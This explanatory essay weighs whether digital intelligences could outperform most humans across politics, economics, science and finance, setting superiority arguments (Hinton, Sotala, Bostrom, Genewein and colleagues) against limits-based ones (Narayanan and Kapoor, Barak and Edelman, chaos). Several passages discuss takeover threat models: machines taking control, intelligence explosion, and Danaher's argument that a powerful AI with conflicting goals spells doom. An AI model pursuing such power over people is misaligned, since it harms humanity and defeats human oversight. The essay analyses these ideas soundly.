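# Could digital intelligences outsmart most humans in politics, economics, science and finance, and what would it take?

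## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A digital intelligence is a system that runs as software on digital computers and does tasks that require thought when humans do them. Some researchers hold that one such system could become able to outperform most people in many fields at once, including politics, economic work, science and finance. Machines have beaten people at single tasks, such as chess, for decades. This claim goes further because the same system would have to outperform most people in every field, and in several of them people would be trying to stop it. How plausible the claim is depends largely on which people the system has to beat and what counts as beating them, and writers on the subject disagree about both.

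### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made an early version of the prediction in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines began to think, they would not take long to surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He did not list the fields in which machines would surpass people or propose a way to measure it.

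Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, was more specific and discussed all four fields in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He pictured machines that would take on the hardest problems of science and make "useful political and economic suggestions", and guessed that they would arrive in 1978. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might reach a limit and leave people with machines good mainly at retrieving information, though he expected even those to transform scientific research and trading methods.

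Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Later writers start from this definition. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

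The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect far ahead of the best human brains in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition most people now use comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This later definition doesn't mention the best brains, so people can disagree about which humans the intellect must outperform.

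Good and Bostrom both set a standard far above "most humans", so a system could beat most people in all four fields and still fall well short of superintelligence. The two claims are easily confused. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain that writers treat superintelligence, ultraintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human breadth) as the same thing. Yet they summarise *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from April 2025, as the thesis that AI will become smarter than the majority of humans. This greatly understates the forecast, whose scenario continues to superintelligence.

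### How a present-day system works

Developers build today's leading systems from neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Numbers called weights record those strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training consists of adjusting the weights. The developer gives the network some data and has it predict other data, such as the next word of a web page. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chemistry, so whatever the network has learned of them is stored in the weights.

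This first stage, pre-training, supplies general background knowledge. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), pre-training took weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to do particular kinds of task well.

To run a trained model, a computer passes a text through the model's layers, produces the next fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so extra computing at the time of use can improve results, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. Running a model, unlike training it, does not normally change its weights, so a model that solves a hard problem once is no better at it the next time unless someone has trained it again or saved its notes. A developer can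 run many copies of a model at once from the same weights.

A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. It does this through a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Suppose the task is to find an error in a company's accounts. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model produces a command, such as one to open a spreadsheet. The scaffold carries out the command and sends the contents back to the model, and this repeats until the model returns an answer. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a test result measures the model and scaffold together.

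This makes it harder to say what counts as one digital intelligence. A single system counts as one competitor, even if it calls tools, but it is less clear whether a thousand copies should. Good noted in 1962 that once machines communicated closely enough, calling them one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. That seems reasonable where the copies share weights and work on one goal, but a fair comparison would then set them against a human workforce rather than one analyst.

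### Whom the system has to beat

The comparison standard is the person or group the system is measured against. It could be a typical adult, a working professional, the best experts, people who use AI themselves, or an organisation. These standards are very different, and many disagreements about machine superiority arise because people have different ones in mind.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known scale in 2023. It separates performance, meaning how a system compares with humans at a given task, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists these definitions alongside several rival ones. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the scale's levels. A "competent" general system performs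 at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The systems of about 2024 reached only the level below "competent", called "emerging", which corresponds to unskilled humans.

The claim is much harder to meet if a system is compared with skilled adults rather than all adults. Most adults have never priced a bond or proved a new theorem, so a system that makes any progress in research mathematics can beat most humans without matching the median mathematician. Definitions of AGI differ on which comparison to use. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human-level performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Morris's "competent" level, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe that level as the median of *skilled* adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the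 versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems from 0% to 100%.

"Most humans in all four fields" could mean most people in each field separately, or most people in all four at once. Suppose a system beats a share *p* of people in each field. If skill in one field were unrelated to skill in another, it would beat a share *p*⁴ in all four. At *p* = 0.5 that is one person in sixteen, about 6%. To beat half of all people in all four at once, the system would have to beat about 84% in each. If the same people ranked highest in every field, 50% in each would be enough. Human abilities tend to go together, but far from perfectly, so the real requirement lies between 50% and 84%.

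People who use AI are a difficult standard to test AI against, because they improve as it does. In 1965, Good expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines working closely together until an ultraintelligent machine existed. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore limit the people in the comparison to the technology of 2010. To count as a superintelligence under their definition, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They also consider, but do not adopt, a stricter test under which a system qualifies only when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results.

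Sources disagree about whether organisations count as superintelligences. Bostrom said in 1998 that companies and the scientific community do not, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. In Columbia University's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that markets, democracies and corporations are already superintelligences. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts nations and corporations as human.

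A test can treat a bank as an opponent whether or not the bank counts as an intellect. It does need to account for the fact that organisations are strong and weak in odd places. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. The company reacts no faster than the one employee who sees the theft. Its intelligence went into the procedures, months or years earlier. A fast machine would probably beat such a company at reacting to surprises but have a harder time wherever the company has prepared.

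Broad superiority means doing better than a stated comparison standard in all four fields during the same period. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but they are separate systems, and neither has both abilities. Genewein and colleagues exclude both from superintelligence for this reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to a simple split between "narrow" and "general" systems and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks mastered, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. A high score in one field is weak evidence of ability in another, because current systems have what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged" abilities, excelling on difficult tests but failing at some basic tasks.

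### Solving a problem and defeating an opponent

Solving a problem better than a person does is different from defeating a person who is trying to win. A proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who else is working on the theorem, but the result of an election depends on what the other candidates do.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how hard it is to define superiority over an opponent. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) compares a machine with a rational human player across a class of games. The machine is superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts judge its strategy to be at least average in every game. The last condition, though modest, is included because the meaning of "superhuman" is unclear outside zero-sum games, in which one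 side's gain is the other's loss. In a negotiation, for example, both sides can do well or both can walk away with nothing, and a strategy that is excellent against a perfectly rational partner may go badly with ordinary people.

Science consists mostly of solving problems. Genewein and colleagues mention, among other AI results, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. The problem was hard, but it did not change in response to attempts to solve it.

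Economic work has both kinds of task. The same list includes the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. That job is finished when the new version works. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) quotes a challenge of the second kind from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which is to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. Other sellers can respond by cutting their prices or copying the product. If a thousand people gave the same agent this challenge, its copies would compete for the same customers.

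In finance, estimating a company's next quarterly profit is a problem to solve, but making money from the estimate is a contest with other traders. The price may already reflect what they know, and an advantage shrinks once they acquire it too. Similarly, in politics, a system might calculate the cost of a tax bill better than any official, but getting the bill through a legislature means persuading or outvoting people who can bargain, stall and change their minds, and who may refuse to deal with a machine.

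The result of a contest therefore depends on money, votes and legal rights as well as intelligence, and it means little unless it is clear what each side had. A side may also win without the ability the contest was meant to measure. Good pointed out in 1965 that a chess program might beat a grandmaster by using a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, giving 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so that memorised openings would not help. The concern is greater for models trained on much of the internet, because their training data may include the test questions. Even tests without this problem can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

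A convincing test of the claim would have to run the same system on fresh tasks in all four fields, against real opponents where a field has them. It would report the date, the scaffold, the number of copies and the cost, along with exactly who the humans were and what tools and time they had.

Researchers give three main answers to whether a system could pass. The first is that digital minds have advantages over brains that make broad superiority likely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds this view, largely because copies of a digital mind can share what they learn. The second is that the world limits what any intelligence can achieve, which is close to the position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". The third is that present methods lack abilities that superiority requires, such as learning from experience in a lasting way.

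## The case that digital minds would surpass humans broadly

The argument for broad superiority begins with the differences between computers and brains. Many of these are not specific to one field, so if they favour the computer in science, they should also favour it in politics and finance. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the differences into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. His "digital minds" include both artificial systems and uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds.

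Sotala distinguished intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. Digital minds could therefore win a contest by being numerous or rich as well as by being intelligent.

### Hardware

Sotala starts with the smallest computer that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a brain. Any hardware beyond that counts as an advantage, because people can't add to their brains.

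A computer with more serial speed finishes each step sooner, so a digital mind running on it has the same thoughts in less time. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. Speed would help most where the first to act wins, as in trading on news.

Most recent gains in computing have come from running more processors side by side, but this speeds up only the part of a task that can be shared among them. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task and the rest has to run in order, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With 95% of the task shared among a thousand processors, the speed-up is just under 20, and adding more processors cannot raise it past 20. Sotala replies that the extra processors can be used to work on a larger problem instead. A drug search could cover more molecules,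 for example, or a mind could weigh more considerations before each decision.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that, all else being equal, an AI could think a million times faster than a person, because microprocessors operate around a million to a billion times faster than neurons. It would then have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation. The arithmetic is right, but all else is far from equal, because a transistor switching is a much smaller event than a thought, and a large model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce one fragment of a word. Today's models write faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster. Their lead in reading is clearer, since they can take in several books within seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note.

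### Self-improvement

A digital mind with access to its own source code could change how it thinks. It could also make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them at length and keep the best. Sotala cites evidence that such software changes could matter more than faster hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000.

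A digital mind might also design new "modules", parts that specialise in one kind of information, as the visual cortex does in people. Sotala gives the example, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, of a module for computer code. It would recognise when two differently written programs perform the same calculation, much as people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A digital mind also wouldn't have to get bored or tired, although one that could edit its own motives might end up making itself believe it was succeeding when it wasn't.

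Nearly all of this depends on minds being easy to understand and modify, as Sotala himself says. Today's neural networks fit that assumption poorly, because a system that could read all its own weights would have perhaps a trillion numbers and no explanation of what any of them does.

Self-improvement has therefore taken a less direct route, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI can do this by writing better code and designs, producing better training data, or dividing work among specialised agents. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, improved by producing its own training data. It played against itself, searched ahead for better moves than its network would have picked alone, and then trained the network on the results, which made the next search better. This worked because the rules of a game determine who won. General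 intelligence has no comparably quick and reliable score, which Genewein and colleagues consider one of the most plausible reasons that self-improvement might stall.

In September 2026, Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in AI capability, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

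### Human handicaps

Machines could also gain from human mistakes. When asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. They then overlook reasons why the growth might stop, which costs money in finance. Sotala also discusses the theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, true or not. If that is correct, a mind without this bias could be far better at finding true theories, including in politics, where people have strong social reasons to agree with their own side.

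People instinctively treat other minds as human, so they would also have trouble predicting digital minds. Digital minds might have trouble predicting people at first, but Sotala expects people to fall behind if digital minds can change themselves faster than anyone can study them.

This part of the argument looks weaker now than it did in 2012. Sotala supposed that an artificial mind might never acquire human biases. But current models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them partly on human judgements of their answers. Hendrycks points out that training on these judgements rewards a model for saying what people *think* is right. The model therefore learns the judges' mistakes too.

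### Co-operation

A person needs two or three decades to become productive, and raising a child to 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 by the estimate Sotala uses. A copy of a digital mind can start work immediately and costs only the hardware it runs on. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sotala draws on, expects copyable workers to take over large parts of the economy quickly. Employers could copy whichever mind accepted the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type. Even with each copy earning little, the copies would together control a great deal of wealth.

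Whether they could use that wealth depends on how well they worked together. Large groups of people often fail at this even when they all want the same thing. If a new law would benefit every company in an industry, each company has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Copies with one shared goal and no concern for their own survival would have no such reason. In a 2013 post discussing Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher wonders whether it would be this simple, since self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine.

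Communication would also be easier for digital minds. Human organisations need layers of managers because no human can talk to thousands of people at once. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive or politician could, almost literally, talk to every employee or voter.

Human organisations already get some of these benefits. A company can hire more people to work in parallel, but it can't make any of them think faster. As it grows, it tends to become less efficient, and small groups inside it can divert it from its goals. Sotala thinks this may be the greatest weakness of organisations compared with digital minds.

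A weakness of identical copies is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose each member of a group of 1,001 has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if all 1,001 give the same answer for the same reasons, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single member. Developers can vary the copies' instructions or training, but the more the copies differ, the less certain they are to co-operate perfectly. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical language models can gain from working together.

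### How copies share what they learn

The best-known argument from co-operation is Hinton's. He gave a version of it in Cambridge in May 2023, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and another that November under the title *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

Hinton begins with hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise manufacturing, but in return the same model can run on many machines. Brains need much less energy, but each brain's connections work only with its own neurons, so what it has learned dies with it. Because a teacher can't copy her connections into a pupil's brain, she has to put her knowledge into words, and the pupil has to adjust his own connections until he can produce similar answers. Hinton calls this process "slow and painful".

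Digital copies can avoid it. Suppose a thousand copies start with identical weights and each reads a different batch of text. Each copy works out how it would change every weight in order to predict its own batch better. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average. If *w* stands for the current weights and Δₖ for the change that copy *k* proposes, the new weights of every one of the *K* copies are

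*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)/*K*.

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned from a thousand batches after processing only one. This works because, in the simplest form of training, each copy's proposed change is proportional to the slope of the prediction error on its batch. The average of the slopes on a thousand equal-sized batches is exactly the slope on all the batches combined. The copies therefore take the same step one machine would take after processing every batch, in about a thousandth of the time, apart from the time they spend communicating. Developers already train large models this way.

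Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview that Digital Scholarship reposted, he added that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more. He concluded that they probably had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Hinton often uses bits to compare how much information people and digital copies can share. Summaries of his talks by Stellar Moments and TeamDay, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, put the information in a sentence at about 100 bits. The figure for digital copies depends on the size of the model. Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", in a conversation excerpted by CEOInterviews in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

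That assumes about one bit per connection. If the copies instead send a 16-bit number for each of a trillion weights, each copy sends 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in a single exchange. At 100 bits a sentence, this equals 160 billion sentences, which would take a person about 25,000 years to say at one sentence every five seconds without sleeping.

This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because the number of bits sent isn't the amount learned. Suppose a copy has read only one 100-bit sentence. Its proposed change still takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but because all the copies started with the same weights, the change contains no information beyond what the sentence would have given them. Sending the sentence would take far fewer bits. Averaging the changes saves study time, since the other copies don't have to work through the text themselves. A thousand copies can cut that time by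 up to a factor of a thousand, which is still an enormous advantage and fits Hinton's "thousands of times" much better than the billions that come from counting bits.

Averaging also works only between nearly identical copies. Two networks trained separately may store the same knowledge in different places. If one uses certain connections for French grammar and the other uses the corresponding ones for chess, the average will probably be bad at both. Models from rival companies therefore have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do.

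Recorded experience is easier to share, but a record doesn't always contain enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. The record of a skilled negotiation, for example, may show every offer but not what the negotiator knew when she made it. Copies also don't normally change their weights after release, so a thousand agents working for a thousand companies learn nothing from one another unless a developer collects their experience and trains on it.

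Hinton's argument is strongest as an explanation of why one model can know so much about so many subjects. His further claim that digital systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us" needs further argument. A chatbot has read far more than any person could, so its wider knowledge doesn't show that it learns more from each page or reasons better about what it has read.

### Speed, numbers and quality

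Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way humans are smarter than other animals.

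Each form suits different work. Speed helps with long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. A collective does well when its members can work on parts of a problem separately, as in a search for errors in a large program. Neither helps much if the problem requires an idea that none of the minds could have, however long they thought, because that would take minds of higher quality. Bostrom argued that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so in the long run it may not matter much which comes first.

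A system could beat most people without quality superintelligence. The skills of an ordinary professional in each of the four fields would be enough, since very few people are competent legislators, managers, scientists and investors at once. Speed and copying would add to its lead without making any copy cleverer. This is probably the best version of the case, because it relies on computers' clearest advantages.

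### Why progress might not stop at human level

Genewein and colleagues made a similar argument in June 2026. The 14 authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. They list six advantages of digital intelligence: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and rapid sharing of experience. A copy includes the system's memory as well as its weights. If an agent had spent a month learning how a company's accounts worked, its owner could make fifty more agents with the same knowledge.

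They also acknowledge that digital computation has disadvantages. Brains use analog computation, which could in principle need less energy. They discuss a suggestion by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep models of the world because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to work out what matters and what the listener already knows. A machine that can send and receive everything may never need to learn this.

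Genewein and colleagues argue against a plateau because all six advantages grow with computing power, while brains stay as they are. They estimate that effective computing power, which also counts improvements in software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down. On this view, human intelligence is one point on a long scale, and there is no particular reason for machines to stop there. Even if individual models did stop, developers could keep running more of them at higher speeds. Genewein and colleagues therefore call a plateau at or near human level "unlikely", at least for AI collectives.

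One objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective computing power kept growing tenfold annually, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. Their reply covers only the thinking, since the researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

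Another objection is the "abstraction barrier" proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of the authors. Present models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. A modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collectives might still get far beyond human level by scaling up, but it isn't obvious why many systems together would find a concept that none of them can form alone.

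The barrier matters less for the claim about most humans, because most people never form a fundamentally new scientific concept either. AI also seems able to achieve a lot without forming such concepts. Genewein and colleagues' own list of AI achievements includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

### From advantages to a decisive advantage

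Hendrycks draws the broadest conclusion from these differences, arguing that AIs will probably be able to significantly outperform humans in *any* endeavour, including those that need creativity or social skill. Besides speed, he points to their ability to learn many subjects at once, replicate quickly, and form larger groups. He says people can maintain only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI could maintain thousands or even millions with other AIs. He also cites the game of Go, in which programs struggled for years but quickly surpassed human players once they had caught up.

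Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and see immediately who won. No one can rerun an election or a trade negotiation a million times. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect machines to surpass humans quickly once they can practise a task easily, but he does not show that every field allows such practice.

Danaher makes it easier to see what the argument still needs. He calls the central claim the Decisive Advantage Thesis: future artificial intelligences could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. He doesn't number the steps that support it, but the reasoning in his IEET post amounts to this:

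1. Machines can acquire all the competences that general intelligence requires. (Empirical)
2. Machines with those competences would also have advantages over people in hardware, self-improvement and co-operation. (Empirical)
3. Taken together, these advantages would be large enough to be decisive. (Empirical)
4. Therefore, machines with general intelligence would have a decisive advantage over people.

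The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement has to be about whether the premises are true. The evidence for digital advantages is strong for copying, memory and reading speed, but weak for a system's ability to understand and redesign its own mind. Whether machines can acquire every competence depends on what present methods lack. The claim that the advantages would be decisive has the least support, because Sotala lists ways machines would differ from people without measuring how much each difference matters.

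Danaher uses the thesis in a larger argument about danger. If an entity is vastly more powerful than humans and has goals that conflict with theirs, doom is likely to follow. Any AI that exceeds human intelligence is likely to have both that power and such goals, so doom is likely if one arrives. The thesis supports only the premise about power. That premise and the one about goals are both empirical, and the prediction that such power and goals together would lead to doom is mostly empirical too.

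He thinks the advantages Sotala describes make a "reasonably powerful" case for the thesis, but adds that they must be the *right kind* of advantage for the conclusion being drawn. The same is true in each of the four fields. Reacting in a thousandth of a second can decide who profits from a news report, but it does little to help an investor judge whether a company will still exist in ten years. A thousand copies can check a thousand mathematical hypotheses at once, but they would still need someone to give them a vote in a legislature.

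## The case that the world limits what intelligence can win

Copying, memory and speed make a mind better at thinking, but how much that helps depends on the contest. If two people bet on a fair coin, the cleverer one has no advantage. Several researchers argue that chance plays a larger part in much of politics, business and finance than comparisons with chess suggest. If they are right, a system could be far more capable than any person and still win by only a little.

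### Power, tools and the best possible result

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They also accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they doubt that this will produce machines that people can't compete with or control.

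Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but only modern people have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. On this view, AI is another tool, so each improvement in it also makes people more powerful, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

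They then ask where a better mind would produce a much better result. Narayanan, in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. In chess the limit is computational, because a machine can examine enough positions and people can't, but he thinks most tasks are unlike chess. In writing the limit is intrinsic, presumably because even the best essay can't be much better than a very good one. In medical research the limit is knowledge, because nobody yet has the facts that would settle its open questions.

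A more intelligent researcher still needs facts that reasoning alone can't supply. AlphaZero mastered its games after only a few hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades. The cars also improved through practice, but developers could let them practise on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Testing a drug or an economic policy likewise means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect societies to permit a rapid increase in such experiments for the sake of AI development. Much of the knowledge within organisations is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn each one's methods separately.

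The last part of the argument is the idea of a performance ceiling, the best result that any competitor could achieve at a task. If a football team has a 60% chance of winning each match, even a perfect forecaster who picks it every time will be wrong about 40% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this unavoidable part "irreducible error". Where it is large and trained people are already close to the ceiling, a machine has little room to beat them. They name two such tasks and make a prediction about each:

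- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction and persuasion experiments the second, although both leave some room for interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as running out of patience in a long argument. Because the condition about self-interest is strict, neither result from one evaluation they discuss would count against the second prediction. Some subjects lost nothing by changing their minds, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

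### Short tasks and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They assume for the sake of argument that a single system will one day far outperform all of today's humans across many fields, then ask where its lead would be largest.

Barak and Edelman think AI's advantage depends mainly on how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer's bridge design or a programmer's code can be tested on its own merits, so they call such goals short-term, along with choosing shares to maximise next week's return. Maximising a company's value over ten years, or a country's output over a generation, is long-term, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expect AI's advantage to be large for short-term goals and much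 smaller, if it exists at all, for long-term ones, which would make an AI engineer much more useful than an AI chief executive.

A short-term goal can take a lot of work. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google for withholding the code and the prompt, which ran to many thousands of lines. But they counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Building the system was still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because anyone with the finished system can run it and see whether it works.

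Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to shrink, mainly because complicated forecasting methods beat simple ones only up to a certain time horizon. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb does, but for a day several months away, neither can do much better than the average for that time of year. They expect the same in business and politics, because many people whose actions are hard to predict affect the result. An elaborate plan that prepares for every countermove is then of little use, since events soon diverge from it.

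Another reason is that training gets harder as plans get longer. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward in about 37% of attempts if the plan has 100 steps, but in only about one attempt in 23,000 if the plan has 1,000, which leaves it very little to learn from. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do.

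Barak and Edelman also cite the test scores of people who became leaders. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The figure was 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees, who earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

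This evidence is weaker than it looks. The chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.6 for medium ones and 0.85 for the largest, which suggests that the ability matters, or at least that the people who choose leaders think it does. The scores also cover only people who got the jobs, so they can't show how well someone far above the human range would do in the same job.

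The last reason is trust. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for a reason that takes millions of positions to explain. A board of directors would similarly have to follow an AI chief executive's strategy blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do so. They think an AI adviser that explains its recommendations is more plausible. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain how this should increase market share. The directors could then check whether market share rose.

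One reader of the essay objected that science needs long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This makes the distinction between engineers and executives less clear, but mathematicians could check the proof once they had it, whereas even after a company succeeds, people may still disagree about whether the cause was strategy or luck.

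### The limit from chaos

The comparison with weather has a precise form in the mathematics of chaos. A system is chaotic if two almost identical starting states soon develop in very different ways. A small error in measuring the present state then grows exponentially, so after a time *t* an error *δ* has become about *δ*e^(*λt*). The forecast fails once the error exceeds what the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to that tolerance and solving for the time gives the formula that Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derive:

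*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Here *T* is how far ahead the forecast remains useful, *δ* is the error in the initial measurement, and *Δ* is the largest error the forecaster can accept. The Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, is the rate at which small errors grow, and 1/*λ* is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps very little. If a forecaster measures the present a million times more precisely, *δ* falls by a factor of a million and *T* rises by ln(1,000,000)/*λ*, or about 14/*λ*. Suppose errors grow by a factor of e every two days and the forecaster can accept an error a hundred times the initial one. The forecast is then good for about nine days. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by 28 days, to about 37, and a further millionfold improvement would add only another 28.

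A more intelligent forecaster would still face this limit. It might build better instruments or a better model, but any remaining error would grow. Halving *λ* would double the forecast horizon, but *λ* is a property of the system, so the forecaster can't reduce it by thinking harder.

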